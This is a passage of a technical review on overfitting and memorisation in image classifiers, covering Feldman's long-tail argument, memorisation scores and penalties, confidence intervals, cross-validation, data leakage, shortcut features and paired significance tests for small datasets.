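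Even an accurate estimate of the error doesn't show whether another way of training on the same pictures would have done better, which determines whether a network has overfitted. Such an estimate is most useful alongside a modest labelled test set, for small collections where unlabelled pictures are plentiful and labels are expensive.

### Why a perfect fit can be harmless

The experiments show that networks can fit all their training data and still do well on new data, but they don't explain why. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) examines the proposed explanations from the perspective of philosophy of science.

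The random-label test counts against an early idea that classical theory still applies because training reaches only a small, simple set of the classifiers a network could represent. A procedure confined to such a set could not have fitted random labels.

The usual explanation now is that many settings of a large network's weights fit the training set perfectly but disagree about new pictures, and training tends towards those with small weights or smooth predictions, as in the toy model with two inputs. These happen to do well on new pictures. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe one mathematical account in which the fitted function is the sum of a simple part that makes useful predictions and a "spiky" part. The spikes bend the function at individual training examples, just enough to match wrong labels, and barely affect it elsewhere.

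For example, if a cat photograph in the training set were mislabelled "dog", the network would label that photograph and nearly identical pictures "dog", but would still label other cats correctly. Training accuracy would be 100%, with the memorised mistake counted as correct, and almost no new pictures would be mislabelled because of it.

Sterkenburg and colleagues accept most of this account but find a gap in it. Classical theorems connect the simplicity of a whole family of classifiers to their error on new data. The new explanation relies on the simplicity of one classifier, and the authors know of no theorem that links this to good predictions without further assumptions. How simple a single function is also depends on how it is described, so calling the preferred solutions "simple" presents an assumption about the task as a general principle. The preference may work well for photographs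 but badly for other data.

Whether a perfect fit is harmless therefore needs checking for each small collection. Two results with the same kind of image and network make a harmless fit more likely, but the theory doesn't guarantee it for a new task.

Suppose that even the best possible classifier would be wrong on 10% of new pictures, because some pictures are ambiguous or some labels are wrong. Any network with 100% training accuracy then has a generalisation gap of at least 10 points, however good it is, so a 10-point gap can't be evidence of harm.

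### A few hundred images

These results may not hold for small datasets, because most of them come from collections of 50,000 images or more. A network trained on 300 images has seen far less variety, and possibly none of the many solutions that fit those images would work well on new ones.

Classifiers with the same training accuracy can perform differently on new data even when the training set is much smaller. Birchfield's three networks all fitted 12 noisy pictures perfectly, but their validation accuracy differed by more than 20 points. Perfect training accuracy is, if anything, less informative on small datasets, because fewer pictures are easier to memorise. Attri and Guth found that fitting random labels requires a wider network as the training set grows.

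Fitting speed also becomes less useful for telling true labels from random ones as the training set shrinks. Attri and Guth fitted a simple curve to the number of epochs a network needed to reach 95% training accuracy. With 50,000 pictures, the curve gives about 12 epochs for true labels and 36 for random ones. With 3,125 pictures, their smallest set, it gives about 34 and 59. Extended to 300 pictures, it would give roughly 260 and 285, which are nearly the same. They ran each setting once and warn against precise extrapolation, but the trend suggests that a network takes about as long to fit true labels as random ones when the training set is very small.

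There is less evidence on whether a perfect fit is harmless at this size. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) includes a side experiment on the MNIST digits in which ten hidden units were enough to fit every training set perfectly. Test error kept falling as the networks became wider, though more slowly for the small training sets. Handwritten digits are among the easiest images to classify, so this is weak evidence about photographs. The losses of the deeper ResNets on 5,000 CIFAR images suggest that a perfect fit is not always harmless.

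In theory, a classifier can fit noisy labels perfectly and still have low test error. Researchers call such a fit benign if test error still approaches the best possible, tempered if the noise does lasting but limited damage, and catastrophic if the damage is not limited. The nearest-neighbour classifier that copies one wrong label in ten is a tempered case. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) cites a 2023 result that two-layer networks fit flipped labels benignly when the number of inputs d is at least of the order of n² log n, where n is the number of examples. Ignoring the constant factor, 32 by 32 pixel colour images meet this condition for up to about 30 examples, and 224 by 224 pixel colour images for up to about 170.

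But that result comes from a problem in which the correct label is the same for every input, so the only thing to learn is to ignore the flipped labels. With a few hundred photographs, the larger difficulty is that they may not show enough of what distinguishes the classes, so a network can fit every labelling mistake without harm and still classify new photographs badly.

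## The view that memorising rare images can improve a classifier

A small collection of photographs labelled "bird" might have dozens of sparrows on branches but only one owl in flight. A network that memorises the owl's label may classify the next flying owl correctly, while one that treats the image as noise will probably get it wrong. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that such cases are common enough that the most accurate classifier usually has to memorise many of its training images.

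This view goes further than the claim that a perfect fit can be harmless. Feldman points out that in the problems where theorists proved it harmless, some method that doesn't fit the noise does at least as well. Those proofs therefore don't explain why the best image classifiers fit nearly all their training images.

### The long-tail argument

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of many kinds of image, a few common and many rare. A network often cannot label a kind reliably until it has trained on an example of it. In a training set of n images, many kinds appear exactly once. Some of these each make up about one in n of all images, so they will turn up again among new images, and together they account for a sizeable share. Others are so rare that they will almost never recur, and a few of the single examples are mislabelled.

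When a training set contains only one example of a kind of image, there is no way to know from that set whether the example will help a classifier with new images. Ignoring all such examples reduces accuracy on the kinds that recur, while memorising them all does little harm, because few new images resemble the useless ones. The most accurate classifier therefore fits every training example, including mislabelled ones. It reaches nearly 100% training accuracy but still has a large generalisation gap, because it misclassifies many images of kinds missing from its training set.

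The argument doesn't apply to a mislabelled image of a common kind. A classifier can learn the correct label from the other images of that kind, so memorising the wrong one is unnecessary and can make the classifier less accurate.

For example, suppose that half of all cat and dog photographs are ordinary ones that any trained network labels correctly. The other half is split equally among 50 rare kinds, such as hairless cats or dogs in costumes, so each kind makes up 1% of all photographs. A network that hasn't learned a kind guesses the label and is right half the time. In a random training set of 100 photographs, on average 18.3 of the rare kinds are missing, 18.5 appear once and 13.2 appear at least twice.

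| What the network learns | Training accuracy | Accuracy on new photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs only | 75% | 75% | 0 points |
| Also rare kinds that appear at least twice | 91% | 82% | 9 points |
| Also rare kinds that appear once | 100% | 91% | 9 points |

The network with no gap is the worst of the three. The other two have the same gap, but the one that also memorises the single examples is nine points better on new photographs. If two of those examples had the wrong label, the memorising network would learn the wrong answer for two kinds and score about 89%, still seven points better than the network that ignores single examples.

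Feldman proved a general version of this. In a simplified model, where each kind is a single point with one correct label, the expected error of any learner is at least

lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of single examples it gets wrong),

where τ is the expected frequency of a kind that appeared exactly once in the training set. In the cat and dog example τ is 1%, and a network that guesses on the 18.5 single examples gets about nine of them wrong, which costs about nine points.

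Feldman also considers a more realistic long tail, where the second most common kind is half as frequent as the most common one, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training images, about 17% of the images are the only ones of their kind, and failing to fit one of them raises the expected error by at least 0.47/n on average, where n is the number of training images. With ten equally common classes, the lowest possible error is about 15%, and a learner that doesn't fit these images has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

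Not fitting rare images adds negligible error if few kinds have a frequency near 1/n. The argument also holds only if memorising a label helps the classifier label new images of the same kind. Feldman expects this of nearest-neighbour methods and probably of neural networks. But it is hard to reconcile with the "spiky" account of harmless fitting, in which a memorised mistake affects only nearly identical images. If memorised labels affect so few other images, memorising a rare image would be harmless but also nearly useless. Experiments are needed to measure how widely memorised labels affect predictions in real networks.

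### The memorisation score

Feldman defines how strongly a training procedure A memorises image i of a training set S as

mem(A, S, i) = P(image i is labelled correctly after training on S) − P(image i is labelled correctly after training on S without image i).

The probabilities are over the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. If 95% of networks trained with a picture label it correctly, and 20% of networks trained without it do, its score is the difference between the two, 0.75. An ordinary picture of a dog scores close to zero, because networks trained without it usually label it correctly too.

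The score, averaged over all training images and many possible training sets, equals the generalisation gap. A network with 100% training accuracy and 60% held-out accuracy therefore has an average score of about 0.4. The gap measures memorisation in this sense, but not whether the memorisation helped. In *SoK*, a survey of memorisation research, Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) likewise reject the older practice of treating memorisation and overfitting as the same thing.

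Computing memorisation scores directly would require retraining many times without each image, which takes millions of runs for 50,000 images. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated the scores with far fewer runs. They trained 4,000 networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-100, and 2,000 for ImageNet, using a different random 70% of the training images each time. Each CIFAR-100 image was in the training sets of about 2,800 networks and missing from about 1,200. Its estimated score is the share of the 2,800 that label it correctly minus the share of the 1,200 that do. Thousands of runs are enough because every network contributes to the score of every image.

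Researchers still use these scores as a reference. For example, *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) uses them to check a measure that needs less computation. The original method is practical for a few hundred photographs because each network trains quickly. With 400 networks, the standard error of each score would be at most about 0.055.

### What the memorised images are worth

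In Feldman and Zhang's 2020 experiments, about 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. The high-scoring images were a mixture of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled pictures. Removing the 32% and retraining lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with about 2.6 points for an equally large random set. MNIST showed little memorisation, because handwritten digits vary little and each class has many examples.

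A difference of 0.8 points is modest, though the removed images included mislabelled ones, and removing those should have helped. The bigger problem is that the removal shows only that rare images are useful to train on, not that the network had to memorise them.

Feldman and Zhang came closer to testing that by using the same 4,000 networks to estimate how much each training image raises the chance that a network labels a given test image correctly. On CIFAR-100, they found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image (with a score of at least 0.25) raised this chance by at least 15 percentage points for a test image of the same class. These pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of those 888 depended this strongly on only one training image.

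They then retrained without the training images in these pairs, which made up at most 2% of the training set. Test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop. So memorising labels helps a classifier on similar images and barely affects the rest, as Feldman's argument requires.

Some of this benefit comes from how the dataset was assembled. Feldman and Zhang found that when a training image raised the chance of classifying a test image correctly by more than 40 percentage points, the two were almost always near-duplicates or from the same series of photographs. More than 80% of the pairs were below that level, and in most of these the images looked very similar but were not from the same series.

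Of the roughly 18,100 CIFAR-100 training images that scored above 0.25 for memorisation, at most 1,015 were in a pair. Many of the unpaired images may be useless, as Feldman's argument implies. Others may belong to kinds so rare that the test set is unlikely to include them. A kind that makes up one in 50,000 images has about an 18% chance of appearing among 10,000 test images.

The benefit may also extend to combinations of features that the training set lacks. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, show that a linear model that has memorised examples of two rare features can correctly label a new example that has both, even if the two never occurred together in training. Their experiments with neural networks used only simple data, and the effect depended on the network's design.

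Later removal experiments on other kinds of network gave partly different results. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) reports that in networks that learn from images without labels, removing memorised images again did more damage than removing random ones. *Captured by Captions* (2025) reports experiments on CLIP, a type of network that learns from images paired with captions. Removing up to 100 of the most memorised examples sharply improved accuracy on ImageNet compared with removing random ones. But somewhere between 400 and 800 removals, the networks became worse than those that had lost random examples.

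The suggested explanation is that wrong captions do harm, while unusual but correctly captioned examples help. If wrongly captioned images have the very highest scores, useless examples can be partly told apart from useful ones. In a collection of a few hundred photographs, someone can check the highest-scoring images and correct any wrong labels, which is better than making the network ignore all the high-scoring images.

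### Blocking random labels without losing accuracy

An older result seems to contradict Feldman. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with either true or random labels. They tried several kinds of regularisation, including dropout, weight decay and added noise, each at many strengths. Several methods, dropout most of all, greatly reduced the fitting of random labels while hardly changing the best validation accuracy on true labels.

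Arpit and colleagues also found that networks learn shared patterns before they memorise. When they replaced some of the labels with random ones, validation accuracy peaked before the network had fitted the training set. They concluded that networks do not fit real images by brute-force memorisation. This suggests regularisation could prevent memorising with little loss of accuracy.

Feldman replies that these networks were still memorising. With true labels, nearly all of them reached near-perfect training accuracy but at most 78% test accuracy, so their average memorisation score must have been above 0.2. The only exceptions were networks trained with two methods that blanked out input pixels or added noise to them, which reached around 97% training accuracy. With those two methods, test accuracy clearly fell along with the ability to fit random labels.

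The reply seems right about what the experiment can show, because fitting 50,000 random labels is much harder than memorising a few thousand unusual images. A method can make it impossible for a network to fit the random labels while barely affecting its ability to memorise the unusual images. Arpit and colleagues showed that a network can lose much of its capacity to memorise without becoming less accurate, but their networks still had enough capacity to memorise the rare images.

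### A penalty on memorisation

Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, measured and suppressed memorisation in networks learning the true labels. They gave each training image a second, fixed label, drawn at random from 10,000 possible labels on CIFAR-100 and 100,000 on ImageNet. They then added a layer, the random-label head, that learns to predict these random labels from the network's final features, the numbers the network uses to compute its class scores. The rest of the network trains normally on the true labels.

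Because the labels are random, the head can predict them only if the features contain enough detail to tell individual training pictures apart. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the head got about 70% of the random labels right, compared with one in 100,000 by guessing. An earlier study, *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric* (2024), found that the accuracy of such heads kept rising after training accuracy neared 100%. Training accuracy can therefore stay almost constant while the features become more specific to individual pictures.

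Becker and colleagues turned the measurement into a penalty added to the network's loss. The penalty rises steeply as q, the probability that the head assigns to a picture's random label, approaches 1, and it is multiplied by an adjustable strength. It changes only the layers that produce the features, pushing them towards features from which the head cannot recover the random labels, while the head keeps learning to recover them.

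On ImageNet, the penalty lowered the vision transformer's training accuracy and raised its test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. With new random labels every epoch, there was no memorisation for the penalty to suppress, and test accuracy did not improve. On CIFAR-100, the penalty reduced the head's accuracy to chance in a WideResNet, a wider variant of ResNet. Training accuracy stayed the same, but test accuracy fell even at low penalty strengths. A vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100 also lost accuracy, so the difference seems to come from the data rather than the type of network.

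They argue that the effect depends on how well the training images cover each class. With many examples, the features that a class's images share are mostly real features of that class, and ignoring individual detail helps the network disregard odd or mislabelled pictures. With few examples, the shared features may be accidental, such as the grass behind the dogs. A new picture of a dog indoors may then resemble one memorised picture more than it fits the accidental pattern.

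They tested this in three ways:

- They trained on smaller and smaller parts of ImageNet. The networks memorised more, but the penalty improved test accuracy only when a large part of the collection remained. If memorisation were always harmful, it should have helped most on the smallest sets.
- They gave 10% of ImageNet's training images wrong labels. The penalty then improved test accuracy substantially, as expected, since memorising a wrong label of a well-covered class cannot help.
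- They used ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with few training images for some classes. With the penalty, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. Larger classes sometimes gained and sometimes did not.

All three results fit the explanation, but the evidence has weaknesses. The penalty on ImageNet-LT was ten times as strong as the best setting for the full ImageNet, so a milder one might not have harmed the small classes. Part of the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-100 came from near-duplicates shared by the training and test sets, since the penalty lowered accuracy less on a version without them. The penalty also moved some memorisation to earlier layers instead of removing it. When Becker and colleagues applied it to the last layer of the ImageNet transformer, heads attached to some earlier layers became better at predicting random labels.

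The head also measures something different from Feldman's score, and the correlation between the two was only 0.08 across the CIFAR-100 training images. An ordinary dog picture can have features that identify it individually, even though the network would have labelled it correctly without training on it. The gain on ImageNet therefore doesn't refute Feldman, because a network may discard much of this detail and still retain the labels of its rare images. The failure on small classes is closer to what Feldman predicts, and is more relevant to someone with 50 photographs per class.

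### When fitting the exceptions does harm

Feldman assumes that the rest of the training set doesn't reveal a rare image's label. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where the other images could have revealed it. In the earlier example, where nearly every dog in the training set is on grass, a network that associates grass with dogs can memorise the few exceptions. Its training loss then falls to zero, so training no longer pushes it to learn what a dog looks like. Memorisation hides that the network learned the wrong pattern. The paper's remedy uses predictions on held-out images to detect memorised exceptions and corrects the training accordingly.

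Cheng and Barber (2026), in *Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?*, prove when fitting the noise is necessary and when it is harmful in a simpler problem, predicting a number with a linear model. The model has at least as many weights as training examples, so it can fit every label exactly. The true weights come from a known probability distribution, the prior, and each label is the correct value plus normally distributed noise with variance σ². The training error, the average squared difference between the predictions and the noisy labels, is zero for a perfect fit and about σ² for a model with the true weights.

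Two properties of the prior determine the result. V is the average squared size of the correct values and measures how widely the prior spreads them. J, the Fisher information, measures how sharply the prior's density changes between nearby values, and 1/J is never larger than V. Cheng and Barber show that:

- if σ² is at most 1/J, any model with a training error above Jσ⁴ predicts worse than the best possible model;
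- if σ² is at least V, any model with a training error below σ² − V predicts worse than the best possible model.

A good model must fit most of the noise when the noise variance σ² is far below 1/J, because Jσ⁴ is then a small fraction of σ², and very little of it when σ² is far above V. If, under the prior, the correct values for the training examples are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, then V equals 1/J and the best model's training error is exactly σ⁴/(V + σ²). With V = 1, this error is 0.009 when σ² = 0.1, which is 9% of the noise variance, and 9.1 when σ² = 10, which is 91%.

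When the noise is between 1/J and V, the theorem gives no clear answer, and the ratio of the best training error to the noise can rise and fall as the noise grows. If the prior is very informative, for example that most weights are close to zero, 1/J is usually small. A model should then memorise only when there is very little noise, because the prior helps it separate signal from noise.

By analogy with the theorem, memorising should help most when the labels are reliable and little is known about the task beforehand, and do the most harm when many labels are wrong. The theorem can't set a target for training accuracy, because it concerns linear regression rather than classifying photographs, and nobody training a network knows the prior or the noise level exactly.

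## What held-out images can show, and how precisely

All three views rely on held-out images to estimate a network's accuracy on new pictures and to compare networks trained on the same pictures. In a small collection, both the estimate and the comparison are rough, and several common mistakes make them misleading.

### The margin of error

Suppose a network labels 90 of 100 test images correctly. Its true accuracy, the share it would get right among all the pictures the source could produce, may be higher or lower than 90%. If the true accuracy is p, the accuracy on n test images varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The 95% Wilson interval contains every value of p that lies within 1.96 of these standard deviations of the observed accuracy a. Solving for p gives the two ends of the interval:

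(a + z²/2n ± z√(a(1 − a)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 90 correct out of 100 images, the 95% Wilson interval is (0.9192 ± 0.0619) / 1.0384, or about 83% to 94%. For 900 out of 1,000, it is about 88% to 92%. With ten times as many images, the interval is about a third as wide, because its width is roughly proportional to 1/√n.

Many people use a simpler formula, a ± 1.96√(a(1 − a)/n), which is unreliable near 100%. If a network gets 20 of 20 images right, it gives a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. The Wilson interval is also lopsided, as it should be for shares far from 50%. For example, *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for cleaning image collections, reports that experts confirmed 26 of 150 suspected duplicate pairs. That is 17.3%, with a Wilson interval from 12.1% to 24.2%.

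The interval covers only the chance variation in which pictures ended up in the test set, not the variation between training seeds. It also assumes that the test pictures are independent. Ten photographs of the same dog provide less information than photographs of ten different dogs, so the true margin for a test set full of such series is wider than the formula gives.

### Choosing the best of twenty

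Choosing a network by its validation accuracy can inflate that accuracy substantially when there are few validation images. Suppose 20 settings each give a network that is truly 80% accurate, and the networks make independent mistakes on 100 validation images. Each score then has a standard deviation of 4 points. The best of the 20 scores is typically almost two standard deviations above the average, so the winner will score about 87% on the validation images but about 80% on new ones. With 1,000 validation images, the winner's validation score would be about 82%.

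Real networks tend to misclassify the same difficult images, so their scores rise and fall together and the inflation is smaller than seven points. Nobody knows in advance how much smaller, so only the test set can give a fair estimate of the selected network's accuracy.

The same effect can make a useless remedy look effective. Comparing the best validation score from 20 drop rates with a single run of the plain network gives dropout an unfair advantage of up to seven points.

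### Cross-validation

With 300 labelled pictures, holding out a fifth leaves only 60 for measuring accuracy. If the network gets 48 of them right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 68% to 88%. Five-fold cross-validation divides the pictures into five equal parts, called folds, and trains five networks, testing each on one fold after training it on the other four. Every picture is held out once, so the accuracy is measured from 300 predictions instead of 60. The result describes the training procedure rather than one network, because five different networks made the predictions.

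The folds are not independent, because any two of the five training sets share three of their four folds, and each picture that tests one network helps train the other four. If the collection contains no brown dogs, none of the five networks will learn about them, and the gap will not show in any of the five scores.

This matters when people use the spread of the five scores as a margin of error. Suppose each score has variance s² and any two scores have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is then

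s²(1 + 4ρ)/5,

but the usual calculation, which treats the scores as independent, gives s²(1 − ρ)/5 on average. If ρ is 0.25, the true standard error is about 1.6 times the calculated one. The five scores alone can't reveal ρ, so the calculated margin is best read as a minimum.

Cross-validation can still be much more reliable than a small validation set. In *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, Buturović (2026) compared the two for choosing settings such as the learning rate, weight decay and drop rate. Buturović took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on 100 to 3,000 chest X-rays or skin photographs, running 25 searches for each dataset size and method, with 50 combinations of settings per search. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher score than a randomly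 chosen healthy one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

Buturović measured how far the winning model's validation score was from its score on a large separate test set. With 100 X-rays, this error was on average 0.116 smaller with cross-validation than with a fixed validation set of 20 images. With 3,000 X-rays, the difference was 0.012. The corresponding figures for the skin photographs were 0.109 and 0.017.

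Cross-validation raised the classifiers' test score by 0.051 with 100 X-rays, but by only 0.007 with 100 skin photographs and by at most 0.005 on either collection with 1,000 or more images. Its main benefit is therefore a more reliable estimate of performance, and it took about five times as much training. Drawing a new random validation set for every setting, which some researchers recommend, gave a larger error than using a fixed set in 11 of 12 comparisons, perhaps because a setting can then score best because its validation images happen to be easy.

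### Leakage

Leakage means information about the held-out pictures reaches training. The simplest case is a copy of the same picture on both sides of the split. A nearest-neighbour classifier would label every copy correctly without learning anything about other pictures.

Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, looked for test pictures in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that had copies in the training set. They trained a small convolutional network, used its features to find the closest training picture for each test picture, and had one person inspect the pairs, starting with the closest, until 20 in a row were clearly different. Of the 10,000 test pictures in each collection, 286 in CIFAR-10 and 891 in CIFAR-100 had a duplicate. Most were the same photograph with a shift, a change of scale or different colours.

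A 110-layer ResNet misclassified none of the duplicate test images in CIFAR-10 and 2.9% of those in CIFAR-100, compared with 5.3% and 26.1% of the full test sets. When Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new pictures and retested six networks, the average error rose by 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. The ranking changed only on CIFAR-10, where two networks swapped places, so the duplicates had inflated all the scores without favouring any one design much.

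*Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) examines classifiers that sort malicious programs converted into images. The classifiers correctly labelled 94.1% to 100% of the test images that had a near-copy in the training set. Adding duplicates of training images to the training set did not raise accuracy on copy-free test images towards the inflated figure, so having more training data does not explain such inflated scores.

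The damage is much greater when each patient contributes many pictures. An MRI scan of a brain is a stack of slices, and neighbouring slices look almost the same. Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, trained networks on slices to distinguish patients from healthy people. They used five-fold cross-validation in two versions. One kept all of a person's slices in the same fold, and the other distributed the slices at random. These are the test accuracies of their ResNet-18:

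| People | Split by person | Split by slice |
|---|---|---|
| 200, Alzheimer's disease or healthy | 68.9% | 99.0% |
| 34 of those 200 | 57.5% | 99.0% |
| The same 200, labels assigned by chance | 50.8% | 93.7% |
| 200, Parkinson's disease or healthy | 48.1% | 96.1% |

With real labels, training accuracy was 100% in both versions, so it gave no sign of the problem. With the random labels in the third row, the network still scored 93.7% on held-out slices because it had learned which person each slice came from. The leak therefore hid the memorisation that a random-label test normally reveals.

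Yagis and colleagues list nine published studies of Alzheimer's disease and milder memory problems that clearly have this kind of leakage, with reported accuracies from 90% to 99.9%. The problem may well persist. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease*, a systematic review, reports that about 31% of the studies it covers used slices or patches, and that few of those stated whether they had kept all of a person's images on one side of the split.

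Leakage can add much less than 30 points. *MalariaNet* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2026) used 27,558 images of single blood cells from about 200 microscope slides. Splitting by slide instead of by cell lowered the network's accuracy from 97.1% to 95.6%. That drop was about as large as the variation between seeds, although accuracy fell for all eight designs tested. Leakage distorted the comparisons between designs more. Four components had each seemed to add 0.4 to 0.8 points, but splitting by slide reduced these gains to the level of seed noise. A different final layer had seemed to add 7 points on images from another site, but after retraining without the leak, the gain was 1.8 points, with a seed-to-seed variation of 5.5.

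Copying images before splitting them causes the same trouble. Two of the nine studies on the list made altered copies of their images before dividing them. Oversampling, which repeats the images of rare classes, is just as risky before the split. If each rare image appears ten times and a random fifth of the collection is held out, the chance that a held-out copy has no duplicate in training is about one in two million. The network will then appear to have learned the rare class very well. The remedy is to split first, by patient or by photograph, and to copy only the training images.

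### When the test set is too easy

Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, shows how much a score can depend on which images are held out. Asare trained six networks to sort 7,216 public MRI images into three kinds of brain tumour and "no tumour". The collection comes with a fixed test folder of 1,600 images.

Asare looked for duplicates by computing a 64-bit summary of each image and flagging pairs whose summaries differed in at most 6 bits. This flagged too many pairs because brain scans look similar, so Asare counted a flagged pair as a duplicate only if shrunken versions of the two images had a pixel correlation of at least 0.95. By this standard, 569 test images (35.6%) had a near-copy in the training folder. Asare could trace 305 test images to a patient, and 296 of these came from patients who also appeared in the training folder.

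| Network | Validation | Test folder | Clean test images | Other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-M | 99.1% | 95.6% | 91.3% | 93.0% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny | 98.4% | 95.0% | 90.8% | 93.1% |
| Swin-V2-S | 98.6% | 94.5% | 90.3% | 86.0% |
| ViT-L/16 | 98.4% | 95.3% | 91.7% | 95.0% |
| DINOv2-L | 98.5% | 94.8% | 90.8% | 92.7% |
| MedSigLIP-448 | 99.4% | 95.4% | 91.2% | 77.6% |

The clean images are the 773 test images without a known duplicate or shared patient. The networks scored about four points lower on them, but leakage may not explain the whole gap. Removing the suspect images also removed nearly all the images from one source, on which every network scored above 98%, so the remaining images may be harder. The malware study adjusts for this by reweighting the clean images to match the mix of classes among the leaked ones.

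The last column comes from a dataset reportedly produced by a hospital in Bangladesh. Asare found that 71.8% of its 5,941 images were near-copies of images in the public collection, which left 1,675 for the test. The network with the best validation accuracy scored lowest on these, by more than eight points.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the label in a particular collection but has nothing to do with what the label means, such as grass in the background of dog photos. Held-out images from the same collection have the same correlation, so a network that relies on the shortcut will score well on them too. A larger test set from that collection won't reveal the problem, and neither will splitting medical images by patient.

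Hospital images offer many shortcuts. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* reports that networks could identify, with 100% accuracy, whether one hospital's portable chest X-rays came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department. Pneumonia rates differed between the two groups of patients, so identifying the department would help a network predict the diagnosis. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had an inverted colour scheme and distinctive text. The researchers noticed these differences only when they looked through the images.

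DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined systems that appeared to detect COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. They found that the systems relied on confounding features instead of signs of disease and failed at new hospitals. They blame the way researchers had collected the training images. They also warn that good results on outside data don't prove that a network has learned to recognize the disease, because another hospital's images may contain the same shortcut.

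One partial check is to blank out the object and see whether the network still does better than guessing. A shortcut was likely in Asare's collection because almost all the "no tumour" images came from a single source. With the brain blanked out, simple classifiers using features from pretrained networks still got 84% to 89% of the images right, compared with 25% for guessing. The background alone therefore contained enough information to classify most of the images.

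The fully trained networks made little use of the background. They lost at most 1.3 points when Asare removed it, but dropped to between 26% and 40% when the brain was missing. This check would not detect a shortcut inside the brain region, such as the contrast typical of one scanner. Asare could predict from the networks' features which of two datasets a tumour image came from with 82% to 86% accuracy, compared with 71% for always naming the larger dataset.

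### Comparing two classifiers

When two networks, one trained with dropout and one without, are tested on the same images, neither can get an easier set, which removes much of the luck from the comparison. Images that both get right or both get wrong don't favour either network, so the comparison depends on the images that only one of them gets right.

Suppose that of 200 test images, 17 are classified correctly only with the remedy and 9 only without it. The remedy gains 8 images, or 4 percentage points. The exact McNemar test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the remedy really made no difference. In that case, each of these 26 images would be equally likely to favour either network, and the chance of 17 or more favouring the remedy would be 0.084. Doubling this to allow for an equally large difference in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.17, or about one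 in six.

For the gain to be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, the 26 images would have to split at least 19 to 7, a gain of 6 points. The 4-point gain may still be real, but 200 images are too few to establish it. If 800 images split in the same proportions, 68 to 36, the p-value would be about 0.002.

A paired test can also detect differences that are missed by comparing separate intervals. Asare trained ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny at two image resolutions. Accuracy was 95.9% at the finer resolution and 95.0% at the coarser one, with widely overlapping intervals. But 17 images were classified correctly only at the finer resolution and 3 only at the coarser one, and a paired test on those counts gives a p-value of 0.003.

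Comparing many pairs of networks raises the same problem as choosing the best of twenty. Six equally good networks form 15 pairs, and if the 15 tests were independent, there would be a more than 50% chance that at least one had a p-value below 0.05. The smallest p-value among Asare's six main networks was 0.006. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, giving 0.09, so results on the test folder didn't clearly distinguish any two of the networks. On the outside dataset, 12 of the 15 pairs differed clearly.

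The McNemar test compares two trained networks, not training methods such as dropout, and another seed would produce two different networks. Asare trained each network once, so the p-value of 0.003 doesn't show that finer images would help with a different seed.

*Label-efficient underwater image classification with logistic regression on frozen foundation model embeddings* (2026) illustrates how a single run can beat a rival's score even when the average across runs does not. It reports 100 runs at each training-set size, with a score that averages performance over the classes. At about 1,300 training images, the mean across runs was 87.7%, below the 88.9% published for a rival network, but 2 of the 100 runs beat the rival. At the next larger size, 20 of the 100 did.

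Training both versions with several seeds gives a fairer comparison. Suppose the remedy changes test accuracy by +4, +1, −1, +3 and +3 points across five seeds. The average gain is 2 points, the standard deviation is 2 and the standard error is 2/√5, or about 0.9. With only five values, the 95% interval is the average plus or minus 2.78 standard errors, from −0.5 to 4.5 points, so the remedy might still do nothing. This interval reflects variation between seeds on one test set, and repeating the training doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having few test images.

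### The untuned baseline

Even a comparison with many seeds is unfair if the researchers tuned only one of the methods. To test how much this had distorted research on small datasets, Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2022), in *Image Classification with Small Datasets*, compared a plain network trained with ordinary cross-entropy loss against ten methods published between 2017 and 2021 for training on few images without pretraining. These methods included new loss functions and modified layers.

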